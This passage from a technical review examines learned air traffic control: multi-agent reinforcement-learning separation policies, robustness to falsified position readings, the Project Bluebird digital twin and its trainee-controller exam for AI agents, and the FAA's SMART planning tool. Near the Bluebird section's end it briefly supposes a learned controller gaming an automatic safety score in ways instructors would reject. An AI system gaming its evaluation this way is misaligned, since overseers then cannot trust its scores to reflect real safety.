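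A human controller would look for aircraft C before slowing aircraft A. In Brittain and colleagues' system, A's copy of the network can only set A's speed and depends on C's copy to react. To follow the rule that British trainees learn, the system would have to slow A and C together, which the separate copies cannot coordinate.

Aircraft controlled by identical copies of a policy can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. If two aircraft are equally far from a crossing and both slow down by the same amount, they will still meet there. Brittain and colleagues' policy can break such a tie because it assigns each action a probability and chooses at random. Aircraft that can hover can also deadlock, so that the run never ends. The 2026 hovering-aircraft system therefore needed conditions for removing aircraft from the simulation.

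Guo and colleagues thought that their uncooperative aircraft had also pushed other aircraft into conflict with each other. With two uncooperative aircraft, an average of 0.34 aircraft per run failed in encounters between two aircraft that were both following the policy, compared with 0.21 when the uncooperative aircraft acted at random. With five, the average was 0.17, compared with 0.27 when they acted at random. The tests with new speed limits are better evidence of failure through interaction, because all the aircraft in those tests followed the policy.

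Training does not easily correct these failures, because the reward for a safe crossing depends on both aircraft. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training algorithm cannot separate one aircraft's contribution from the other's. An aircraft can receive a good score for a poor decision because its neighbour made up for it.

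A wider choice of manoeuvres should help, because an aircraft that can climb does not have to slow the one behind it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, trained a policy that chooses among 27 combinations of heading, speed and level. They were concerned that ordinary policies settle on one preferred solution and get stuck when something blocks it, so their policy builds each action by refining random noise step by step, which lets it keep several good solutions available.

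In the densest traffic tested, Li and colleagues' method had a success rate of 94.1 per cent and about 59 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than the next best method. They also credit this reduction to their training schedule, which moves gradually from light to heavy traffic, so it is unclear how much the new kind of policy contributed. A failure rate of almost 6 per cent is high for a system with three ways to resolve each conflict.

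### False positions

A learned controller can also fail because its information about the traffic is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of deliberately falsifying, by small amounts, the readings their learned aircraft received. Falsifying a well-chosen quarter of the readings caused as many collisions as falsifying all of them, and falsifying a tenth was enough to match the effect on losses of separation and delays.

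The number of false readings is a poor guide to the danger. A test that corrupts readings at random moments will underestimate the harm from errors at the worst moments. Falsifying readings at selected moments strongly affected only one of the four versions of the policy, the one that performed best under normal conditions.

Wang and colleagues recommend that operators keep a model's internal design secret while making its decisions understandable to users, but they did not test any defence. Secrecy makes a deliberate attack harder but does not help against faulty sensors. It is also incomplete protection, since the ACAS X stress tests found failures without seeing the program's internal state.

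Small drones routinely fly with inaccurate position data. Zongo and colleagues cite satellite navigation errors of 10 to 60 metres among tall buildings, where signals bounce off walls. They also cite field tests in which 5 to 40 per cent of attempts to feed drones a false signal succeeded. Drones broadcast the positions they calculate, so one drone's error also affects its neighbours. Airliners are less exposed because ground radar provides an independent check.

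One study trained a policy for delivery drones on two routes that cross and later merge. Each drone cruises at about 20 metres per second, adjusts its speed every second and observes up to five others within 500 metres. The study counts two drones coming within 100 metres of each other as a near mid-air collision. In the tests, each observation had a probability $R$ of being wrong, by up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Two drones 100 metres apart could therefore appear 270 metres apart.

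The defence is to include harmful errors in the training. It starts by training an ordinary policy, then trains a second one on a mixture of correct and corrupted readings. The second policy is penalised for choosing differently when a reading is corrupted and for drifting away from the first policy when the reading is correct. Without the penalty for drifting, training became unstable and the drones came too close even with perfect readings.

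Across 100 simulated runs at each error rate, the ordinary policy had almost no near mid-air collisions until about 25 per cent of readings were wrong, and the new policy had almost none until about 35 per cent were wrong. With 95 per cent wrong, the ordinary policy averaged about 18 near mid-air collisions per run and the new one about 5. With correct readings, the two were about equally safe.

Zongo and colleagues also proved a limit on how much performance corrupted readings can cost:

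$$\text{expected loss} \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\, Q_{\max} \sqrt{2B}.$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible magnitude of an action's long-term value, and $B$ measures how far corrupted readings shift the policy's choices on average. The limit grows only in proportion to $R$, but it is too loose to be a safety guarantee. With the paper's $\gamma = 0.99$ and with $R = 0.35$, a shift from 50–50 to 53–47 between two actions gives $B \approx 0.0018$ and a limit of about $2.1\,Q_{\max}$, which is more than the policy could lose.

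The main weakness of the experiment is that each second's error is independent of the last. At an error rate of 35 per cent, only about one in 36,000 sequences of ten readings is entirely wrong, so the policy usually receives a correct reading in time to correct a mistake. In practice, a false signal tends to persist and look consistent, and Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink under those conditions. They also left out communication delays and lost messages, and did not compare their policy with other robust methods.

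*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (July 2026) takes a different approach to the same problem by filtering a drone's actions during flight.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Training on bad readings makes failures rarer without ruling any out. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put into practice the rule that Everett later recommended for fragile decisions. If the reading is $\hat{s}$ and the true state $s$ may differ from it by up to $\varepsilon$, the system chooses

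$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\|s - \hat{s}\| \le \varepsilon} Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the long-term reward for action $a$. Suppose that, at the reading itself, flying straight on has a value of 0.9 and turning has a value of 0.7. If their values could fall to 0.1 and 0.6 within the possible error, the system turns.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow to do in flight, so Lütjens and colleagues calculate a value that the true minimum cannot fall below. They work out the range of inputs each unit could receive and enclose the unit's output between two straight lines. If a unit's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output satisfies

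$$0.75\,z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; 0.75\,(z + 1).$$

Because the calculation uses only straight lines, one formula gives the guaranteed value for an action, without the case splitting that Reluplex needs. For a network with two layers of 64 units, this took about 2 milliseconds per action, compared with 1 millisecond for running the network normally. A full decision among 11 actions took 20 milliseconds.

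They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pass another moving agent, with random errors of up to 0.55 metres or deliberate errors of up to 0.23 metres in the other agent's position. The robot collided less often as they increased the assumed error $\varepsilon$. On a second task, balancing a pole, noise reduced the average score from 199 to 141 out of 200, and the method raised it to 180.

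The guarantee applies only to the network's own estimate of the reward, so if that estimate is wrong, a guaranteed minimum does little to rule out collisions. It also holds only when the real error in a reading is within $\varepsilon$. In one example, the noise reached 0.4 metres while $\varepsilon$ was 0.1. The robot avoided the obstacle, but the guarantee did not cover many of its readings.

Setting $\varepsilon$ high enough to cover every error caused a different failure. Above about 0.1, the robot moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor estimates in situations that were rare in training. They note that even a perfect network might make the robot flee or stop if every action could lead to a collision. A robot can do either safely, but an airliner that flees one aircraft leaves its planned path and may meet another. In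 a crowded sector, where the worst case must allow for errors in many positions at once, every action may look dangerous.

### How much a simple simulator can show

All these experiments leave out much of real air traffic control. In Brittain and colleagues' simulations, for example, every aircraft is of the same type, follows instructions immediately and stays on its route, and none has to enter the next sector at an agreed level. A policy that succeeds in these simulations may depend on those conditions, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real sector.

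The researchers partly accept this. Brittain and colleagues write that academic methods sometimes fail in the real world because of the conditions in which they were developed. They respond that BlueSky is a realistic air traffic simulator that wasn't designed to suit reinforcement learning. Zongo and colleagues similarly argue that a simple model of motion captures what matters for separation. Wang and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and plan to use more realistic simulations, while Li and colleagues say that such systems need extensive safety validation before use.

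The defence of BlueSky is reasonable for aircraft motion, but it does not address the objection about pilots, radio, weather and neighbouring sectors, which cause many of a human controller's difficulties. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (May 2026) at least drops the assumption that all aircraft form one uniform fleet.

Failures in a simple simulator are usually stronger evidence than successes, as with Bak and Tran's collisions. With one reservation, this also applies to the aircraft that lost separation from others flying at constant speed. BlueSky made the constant-speed aircraft easier to predict than real ones, but the ban on turns and level changes made them harder to avoid.

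Changing speed separates aircraft slowly. If two aircraft would reach a right-angle crossing together at 480 knots, one must fall about 7 miles behind for them to pass 5 miles apart. Slowing by 5 per cent takes nearly 18 minutes to do this, whereas a climb of 1,000 feet takes about a minute. Brittain and colleagues suspect that some of their traffic arrangements had no solution, and would alert a human controller in such cases. To tell whether a run failed because of a bad policy or an impossible task, testers would have to search for a sequence of speeds that would have kept the aircraft apart.

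## Project Bluebird: assessing AI agents with the British trainee controllers' exam

Project Bluebird is a British research partnership that tests automated air traffic control in a detailed copy of real airspace and asks college instructors to grade the results. Its members are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 specialists work on the project, which NATS and the public research funder UKRI fund. The project uses the term "AI agent" for any program that makes or suggests control decisions, whether or not it learned how to do so. In 2025 the team tested two agents that were not learned controllers on a version of the exam that trainee human controllers take at the end of their first course, and neither passed.

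### A copy of London's upper airspace

A digital twin is a simulation built from data about a real system and kept up to date with it. Bluebird's twin, BluebirdDT, covers the airspace above 19,500 feet that the London Area Control Centre manages, which has 32 basic sectors. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar tracks, flight plans, weather and human controllers' instructions (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*).

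A researcher chooses a sector for an agent to control. Aircraft outside that sector follow their recorded paths, and each one switches to simulated flight when the agent takes control of it. The agent therefore receives real traffic at realistic times. It can turn aircraft, change their level or speed, or send them direct to a waypoint. A simulated pilot may respond late. The agent is given a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the aircraft.

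Two aircraft of the same type rarely climb or descend identically, because their weights and their airlines' procedures differ. BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, ignores this and gives one path per type. The Bluebird team replaces some of BADA's fixed quantities with random ones fitted to recorded flights. In a descent, for example, the drag at altitude $h$ becomes

$$D(h) = \mu_D(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \phi_i(h),$$

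where $\mu_D$ is the average curve, the curves $\phi_i$ are typical ways in which flights depart from it, and the twin draws new weights $\alpha_i$ for each simulated flight. BADA's energy equations then turn the drag into a physically possible descent. Pepper and colleagues argue that learned controllers need this variety because a program trained on perfectly repeatable flights tends to memorise them and then do badly with real traffic.

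### How accurate the twin is

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, divide the argument for trusting the twin into four claims, each dependent on the ones before it: the recorded data match the real world, the twin's replay matches the recorded data, simulated flights match the replay, and information passes intact between the twin and the agents. Checking the claims separately helps to locate errors. For instance, if a simulated aircraft descends too early, the performance model may be wrong, or the records may list "descend when ready" as "descend now", a common labelling mistake.

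The team checks simulated flights by measuring errors in position along and across the track, altitude, speed and rate of descent. Pepper and colleagues report results for descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, during one week of July 2019. The twin's average prediction was wrong by 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for BADA. This is a clear improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the predicted altitude off by more than the 1,000-foot separation minimum. The comparison may also overstate the twin's advantage, because its training data came from July to September 2019, which includes the test week.

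The random flights should also vary as much as real ones. The simulated and real distributions of the time a 737-800 takes to complete its descent differ by about 32 seconds on average. The share of aircraft that have finished descending by any given time differs by at most 16 percentage points. Keane and colleagues have not set a pass mark for these measures, and neither figure isolates the unusually slow or fast descents that matter most for safety. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use.

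The exam runs in a different part of the twin, which imitates the training college's own simulator and its fictional sector, Medway. The team checked this part more directly, by feeding in instructions trainees had given at the college and comparing the aircraft's positions. Carvell and colleagues report that the average error in the three exam exercises was at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. Instructors thought errors of up to 2.5 miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change which aircraft were in conflict. That limit is loose, since if two aircraft were each misplaced by 2.5 miles in opposite directions, the distance between them could be wrong by a whole separation minimum. But the average errors are only about a tenth of the limit, and the team manually checked the few aircraft that exceeded it.

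This is good evidence that the agents faced the same problems as human trainees, but it gives little indication of how they would handle the variety of real flights, because the college simulator does not include random differences in aircraft performance. The project's published reinforcement learning experiments used a simplified version of BADA, so neither they nor the exam tested an agent against these random differences, which are the twin's most realistic feature.

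### What the exam covers

The first course at the college lasts five months. Trainees work through about 30 practice exercises in which people play the pilots, and then take exercises they have not seen. Machine Basic Training, the version adapted for agents, was developed in a year of workshops with instructors and working human controllers. Agents can run the practice exercises as often as their developers like. The exam consists of three hidden exercises of 30 minutes each.

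British training regulations supply 39 objectives that examiners can assess by watching someone control traffic. The team grades agents in four areas:

- Safety: keeping aircraft apart, and making sure that they will stay apart.
- Controlling: giving effective instructions that suit each aircraft's performance.
- Planning: foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them.
- Coordination: delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level and place.

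An instructor watches each run, marks each area as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each area is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and one small slip will rarely fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

The exam for agents omits communication (radio phrasing and pilots' requests) and human factors (such as resilience after a mistake), both of which human trainees must pass. Agents send their instructions as data, so nobody mishears them. The agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance, and the developers can run the exam without wind. It also omits aircraft without a working transponder, which can defeat several layers of protection at once. These simplifications make the exam easier to run, but they remove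 many of the disturbances that a robust learned controller would have to withstand.

### Whether instructors agree

Grades are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones. Carvell and colleagues collected 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one. The average rank correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means that they ranked the runs identically and 0 means no relation. Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. These are almost the same result expressed in two ways, since for $m$ instructors

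$$\text{average correlation} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1},$$

which gives 0.58 for seven.

The instructors' scores agreed far less when the researchers shuffled each run's scores at random, so chance does not explain the agreement. The instructors were also as consistent about agents as about people. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but "moderate" seems fairer. If scores followed a bell curve, two instructors whose scores had a correlation of 0.59 would disagree about which run was better in roughly three of every ten pairs. Because each exam run has one observer, the written reasons and the assessor's review matter more than any single mark.

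### Why both agents failed

Hawk, one of the two agents, follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon, the other, describes each aircraft's future path as a series of waypoints and levels. It searches for a safe and efficient set of paths using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate plans and keeps the better ones. Neither agent has a policy trained from data or simulated experience, so their results show that the exam can assess software but do not show how a learned controller would perform.

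| Agent and exam date | Satisfactory areas | Unsatisfactory areas |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its optimisation treats the agreed exit conditions as fixed requirements. It did worse in controlling because it tended to use highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches. In January, Hawk failed to get aircraft to their exit levels three times, and one of these failures affected two other sectors. The assessor also thought its plans were short-term. Hawk's developers changed its rules so that it would detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level.

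Pepper and colleagues describe the improved Hawk as close to passing, but it still failed the most important area. Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, and if both rounds used the same ones, the developers had read detailed reports on Hawk's mistakes in them before the second round.

Neither Falcon nor Hawk had a loss of separation, so their safety grades were based on other faults. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart, and recorded six such failures and one unsafe instruction for Hawk.

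### Fail-safe control as a property to verify

Both agents had broken the rule that aircraft should stay separated even if they receive no further instructions. The principle also applies outside NATS. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) likewise says that instructions should allow for a loss of communication, and that an exercise without a collision is not necessarily a success.

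Suppose BAW123 is 4,000 feet below AEU666, which is flying level, and the two will come within 5 miles of each other in three minutes. If BAW123 starts climbing at once at the expected 2,000 feet per minute, it will be 2,000 feet above AEU666 by then, so an ordinary prediction shows no conflict. But if it climbs at only 1,500 feet per minute, or if its pilot starts 45 seconds late, it will be just 500 feet above, and the two will lose separation. The fail-safe rule forbids relying on a later instruction to stop the climb. Clearing BAW123 to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666 satisfies the rule however fast BAW123 climbs and however late it starts.

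In the notation used earlier for reachable sets, let $\mathcal{R}^{a}_t(x)$ contain every traffic state that could arise $t$ minutes after instruction $a$ in state $x$, if nobody gives another instruction. It must allow for all the winds, climb rates and pilot delays in the set of disturbances $W$. The fail-safe instructions are

$$A(x) = \{\, a : \mathcal{R}^{a}_t(x) \cap U = \varnothing \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T \,\},$$

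where $U$ is again the set of states with a loss of separation and $T$ is how long the silence might last. "No instruction" counts as one of the choices for $a$, so an agent that does nothing about a developing conflict also breaks the rule. A learned controller meets the requirement if, for every state $x$ in the operational design domain and every allowed measurement error, its policy chooses an instruction from $A(x)$.

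Like the "safeable" advisories for ACAS X, this property concerns single decisions, so a verifier does not have to follow long sequences of them. It must still cover every arrangement of traffic, which is not yet feasible for a busy sector. It takes less computation to calculate $\mathcal{R}^{a}_t(x)$ during operation, only for the instruction that the learned controller proposes, and to block that instruction if it fails.

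Keane and colleagues already include a version of this rule, called "technical safety", among the twin's automatic scores. This score projects each aircraft's path with wide margins for uncertainty and checks that the aircraft would stay separated without further intervention.

The width of the margin determines how much the check is worth. If $\hat{r}$ is the predicted position of one aircraft relative to another, $r$ the true one and $e$ a limit on the prediction error, *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) uses the fact that

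$$|\hat{r}| > 5 + e \ \text{ and } \ |r - \hat{r}| \le e \quad\Rightarrow\quad |r| > 5.$$

The chance of losing horizontal separation is therefore no greater than the chance that the error exceeds $e$. If predictions for a crossing are wrong by more than 3 miles once in 1,000 times, a plan that keeps the aircraft's predicted positions more than 8 miles apart fails at most that often. ARGOS widens its margins for the same reason. Further instructions and the later layers of protection would have to handle the remaining cases.

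### Turning many small corrections into one instruction

The project also has a reinforcement learning agent, which has not appeared in the published exam results. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) addresses a trade-off in training such agents. A human controller can choose among more than 100 instructions for each aircraft, and an agent given that many choices learns slowly. An agent limited to small adjustments learns faster but issues far more of them than a pilot or a radio frequency can handle.

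They trained a neural network to steer two aircraft through an artificial sector for 30 minutes. At each radar update, every 6 seconds, it can turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, which makes five possible actions. The reward penalises straying from the route and, for the first minute after each action, includes a penalty of

$$r_a = \frac{n}{10} - 1,$$

where $n$ is the number of updates since the last action. Seven turns a minute apart would cost 38.5 in total, whereas seven in a row cost 11.5. The network therefore learns to make its corrections in bursts.

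Action-stacking, applied after training, merges each burst of instructions into one. When the network outputs "turn right 10 degrees", the program adds this to the aircraft's instructed heading but leaves its position unchanged, then runs the network again. It repeats this until the network outputs no action or a turn for the other aircraft. Seven consecutive outputs of "turn right 10 degrees" are therefore issued as "turn right 70 degrees".

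When it only had to follow routes, the network took an average of 113 actions per run without the penalty. The penalty cut this to 14.5, and stacking cut it to 7.2. A network trained to choose directly among 37 actions, with turns of up to 90 degrees, averaged 6.3, which is not significantly different from 7.2 statistically. A separate network for climbs and descents, tested with one aircraft, combined 15 small steps into a single climb.

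Keeping the two aircraft apart was much harder. Over 100 runs, the stacked policy lost separation once and the 37-action policy nine times, after similar amounts of training. The difference is probably not due to chance in the test runs, but retraining both networks might change it. One loss in 100 runs is also consistent with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent, and these runs involved only two aircraft. The stacked policy issued an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds. The average run therefore failed the researchers' own success criterion of fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. The run they use to illustrate collision avoidance needed only seven instructions, far fewer than average.

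The safety part of the reward does look ahead, unlike a score that counts only losses of separation. If $d$ is the current distance between the aircraft and $m$ the smallest distance predicted on their present course, both in miles, the penalty is

$$r_s = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right) e^{-(m/5)^2} \quad \text{for } d < 150.$$

This encourages fail-safe control but does not require it. A predicted distance of 4.9 miles is penalised only about 8 per cent more than one of 5.1, so a shorter route or fewer instructions can outweigh the difference. The prediction also follows a single expected path, whereas the fail-safe rule covers every path that wind and pilots might produce.

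The network would be small enough to verify. With ten inputs and two layers of 64 units, it has about 5,000 weights, fewer than half as many as one ACAS Xu network. Stacking complicates the proof, however, because a 70-degree turn requires eight consecutive runs of the network, seven to choose the turn and one to stop it. A verifier would have to analyse all eight together to show that the final instruction is safe.

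### Checking each plan before using it

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another rule-based agent, which builds the fail-safe rule into its decisions. Mallard is designed for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes. The lanes run 3.5 miles either side of each route's centre line, so they are 7 miles apart. If each aircraft stays within 1 mile of its lane, aircraft in opposite lanes remain at least 5 miles apart.

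Mallard simulates its plan for all aircraft up to an hour ahead, with different winds and pilots who respond slowly. It also simulates 15 minutes without communication, during which aircraft continue under their last instructions. When it finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions in order of preference, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or changing one aircraft's level, and simulates the whole sector again after each change. If three successive changes do not produce a safe plan, it backtracks and tries another combination. If everything fails, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

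These simulations cover only a sample of possible conditions, so a plan that passes may still fail in an untested combination of wind and delay. Kent and colleagues report encouraging reviews by human controllers and early tests on a few exercises, but they had not yet run Mallard on the full exam.

### Seven faults in 90 minutes

Hawk would have received full marks for safety if it had been scored only on losses of separation, but the assessor found seven faults in an exam lasting an hour and a half. Such faults are useful to count because they are far more frequent than the accidents they might cause. If, to use an invented figure, one in 100,000 of them coincided with a blocked radio frequency and led to a loss of separation, Hawk's rate of faults would produce one loss in about two and a half years of continuous operation in one sector. No exam would last long enough to show this, but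 an instructor can see the faults that would cause it immediately.

The exam is much weaker at detecting faults that do not show up in ordinary traffic. By the $3/n$ rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows only that such losses occur less than about twice an hour. The three exercises are also similar in kind to the practice ones, so a learned controller could pass the exam and still fail when conditions change. The policies trained in BlueSky did well in familiar sectors but much worse when the routes or speed limits changed.

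The same grade is therefore weaker evidence about a neural network than about a person, because colleges have long experience of how trainees perform after passing but no such experience with neural networks. Even a person who passes only moves on to more advanced training and is still far from being licensed to control real traffic alone.

Instructors' judgements could still make large-scale testing more informative. Keane and colleagues suggest using instructors' grades to decide how to weight the automatic scores. If the technical safety score flagged the same faults as instructors, the team could run it on far more traffic than anyone could watch. The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one copy could cover 1,200 hours of traffic a day. Developers would have to hold back some instructor-graded runs, since a learned controller trained to maximise the score might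 achieve high scores in ways an instructor would reject.

The project plans to test an agent on live traffic next. Aerospace America describes an experiment planned for 2026, which Keane and colleagues call a shadow trial, in which an agent would receive real-time information about aircraft but could not send instructions to pilots. The agent would encounter real weather and real variation between flights, but aircraft would not respond to its decisions, so researchers would still need simulation to see the effects of its instructions. As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have published results from the trial or exam grades for a learned controller.

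## SMART: the American planning tool that went nationwide in November 2026

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is software that the FAA uses to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and recommend changes in advance. It is used for flow planning, which takes place hours before human controllers issue instructions. A mistake in its advice can overload a sector but cannot by itself turn one aircraft towards another, so SMART needs a different kind of robustness from a learned controller that keeps aircraft apart.

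### From 200 data streams to a recommendation

Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timetables, so they may not discover conflicts between their plans until flights are at the gate or in the air. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford complained in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that no FAA facility had the whole national picture in one place.

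SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of human controllers on duty. It forecasts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends different routes or departure times. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the system runs in the cloud and updates its forecasts through the day. FLYING Magazine's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that SMART would focus first on airspace above 24,000 feet, and that officials wanted forecasts up to six months ahead.

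*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how recommendations pass through three groups of people. FAA specialists in the Washington area study the output and forward recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

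### How much of it is learned

The FAA's public descriptions do not settle this. The fact sheet says SMART works "using AI" but names no model, training data or test results. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI".

A planner of this kind could use trained models to forecast traffic and conventional optimisation to choose routes, much as ARGOS combines trained speed predictions with hand-written rules. It could also use a trained policy to choose the recommendations. Forecasts are easier to check because engineers can compare them with what happened a few hours later, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened under a recommendation that a facility rejected.

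One of the main criticisms came from House Democrats, who worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually refers to language models generating false information, and it is not public whether SMART contains a language model. A simpler forecasting model would not generate a nonexistent flight, but it could still assign high confidence to a wrong storm forecast.

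### Fifty days from Washington to the whole country

On 22 June 2026, the FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) that it had awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract to build SMART and a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services. Airlines already used the startup's software. The larger system will become the technical backbone of the command center, and SMART is an enhancement within it.

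SMART began limited operation on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). At the time, the government expected SMART to cover the whole country by 2028 (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026, *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*), but the FAA extended it to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November.

Lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. Counted from the launch, the 90 days would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA extended SMART nationwide on day 50. The FAA may have had good reasons for moving early, but according to Ryan, its announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

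### What the 180 rerouted flights measure

The FAA said on 10 November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That comes to 30 hours of flying time and about 14,000 gallons in total, with three or four flights rerouted a day.

These are estimates of efficiency. Each saving compares a flight that took place with one that did not, so it depends on how accurately the original route's delay was predicted. An average saving can also include flights that lost time. If 150 of the flights saved 14 minutes each and 30 lost 10 minutes each, the average would still be 10 minutes. A figure for rerouted flights also leaves out the traffic already using the new routes, which may have had to slow down or go around.

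Measuring safety would require counting how often a recommendation pushed a sector over its capacity, and how often local managers rejected one for that reason, rather than minutes or gallons. Even if none of the 180 reroutes had overloaded a sector, the $3/n$ rule would only put the overload rate below about one in 60. The 50 days also fell mostly between the summer thunderstorms and the winter snow, which are the hardest conditions for a planner.

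### The dispute over validation

The FAA argues that SMART is only advisory. FAA staff must review every recommendation, and the software does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The agency made the latter point when it ruled out SMART as a cause of the 13 November ground stop. Bedford argued in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* that better tools would lead to much better decisions.

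The claim about direct feeds is a good reason to doubt that SMART brought down the network, but a weaker reason to trust SMART's advice, which still affects traffic once a local manager accepts it.

On 9 October, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it had explained how it tested the system. They asked how SMART's models perform in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, whether it had waived any review to meet the launch date, and how it would define success in the 90-day evaluation. Another question concerned a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. High-impact systems require testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review,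 and enough training for operators.

These questions are reasonable to ask about an advisory tool, and a provider with a finished safety case could answer most of them from existing documents. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, reports that the lawmakers also wanted to know who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident.

Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool and how the FAA was deploying it (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). They wrote that frontline safety staff apparently had little or no input into SMART's development and only limited training (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). According to the October request for a pause, some staff heard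 about the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

The air traffic controllers' union had welcomed the general idea. In April its president, Nick Daniels, said that "humans will separate airplanes" and that the country had lacked a system for managing its airspace before the day begins (AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*). One could support earlier planning and still object to how the FAA introduced it. Representative Don Beyer, one of the critics, said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

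After the national extension, 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They said they had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated SMART, and they asked for its validation data and its plans for an outage. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that they also raised possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace, and set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. As of early December 2026, neither a reply nor a decision by the Government Accountability Office on the audit appears to be public. Outsiders cannot judge the FAA's tests without published evidence, though the lack of it does not show that the FAA skipped them.

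### Moving congestion instead of removing it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sector A can handle 18 aircraft at once and will have 22 at its peak, while neighbouring sector B can handle 16 and will have 13. Rerouting four flights from A through B would bring A down to 18 but leave B with 17, one too many. Rerouting three and holding the fourth on the ground until the peak has passed would bring both sectors exactly to capacity.

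The general requirement covers every sector, including those the original problem did not touch. Let $n_k(t,w)$ be the number of aircraft in sector $k$ at time $t$ under the recommended plan, and $c_k(t,w)$ the number the sector can handle. Both depend on conditions $w$, such as weather, staffing and late departures. A robust plan satisfies

$$n_k(t,w) \le c_k(t,w) \quad \text{for every sector } k, \text{ every time } t \text{ and every } w \in W,$$

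where $W$ contains the conditions the planner has to allow for.

In the example, suppose a storm drifts into B and cuts its capacity to 12. The reroute then leaves B four aircraft over capacity instead of one, and the diverted flights cannot return to A because it is already full. A planner that uses only the most likely forecast will keep recommending this plan because it works on most days.

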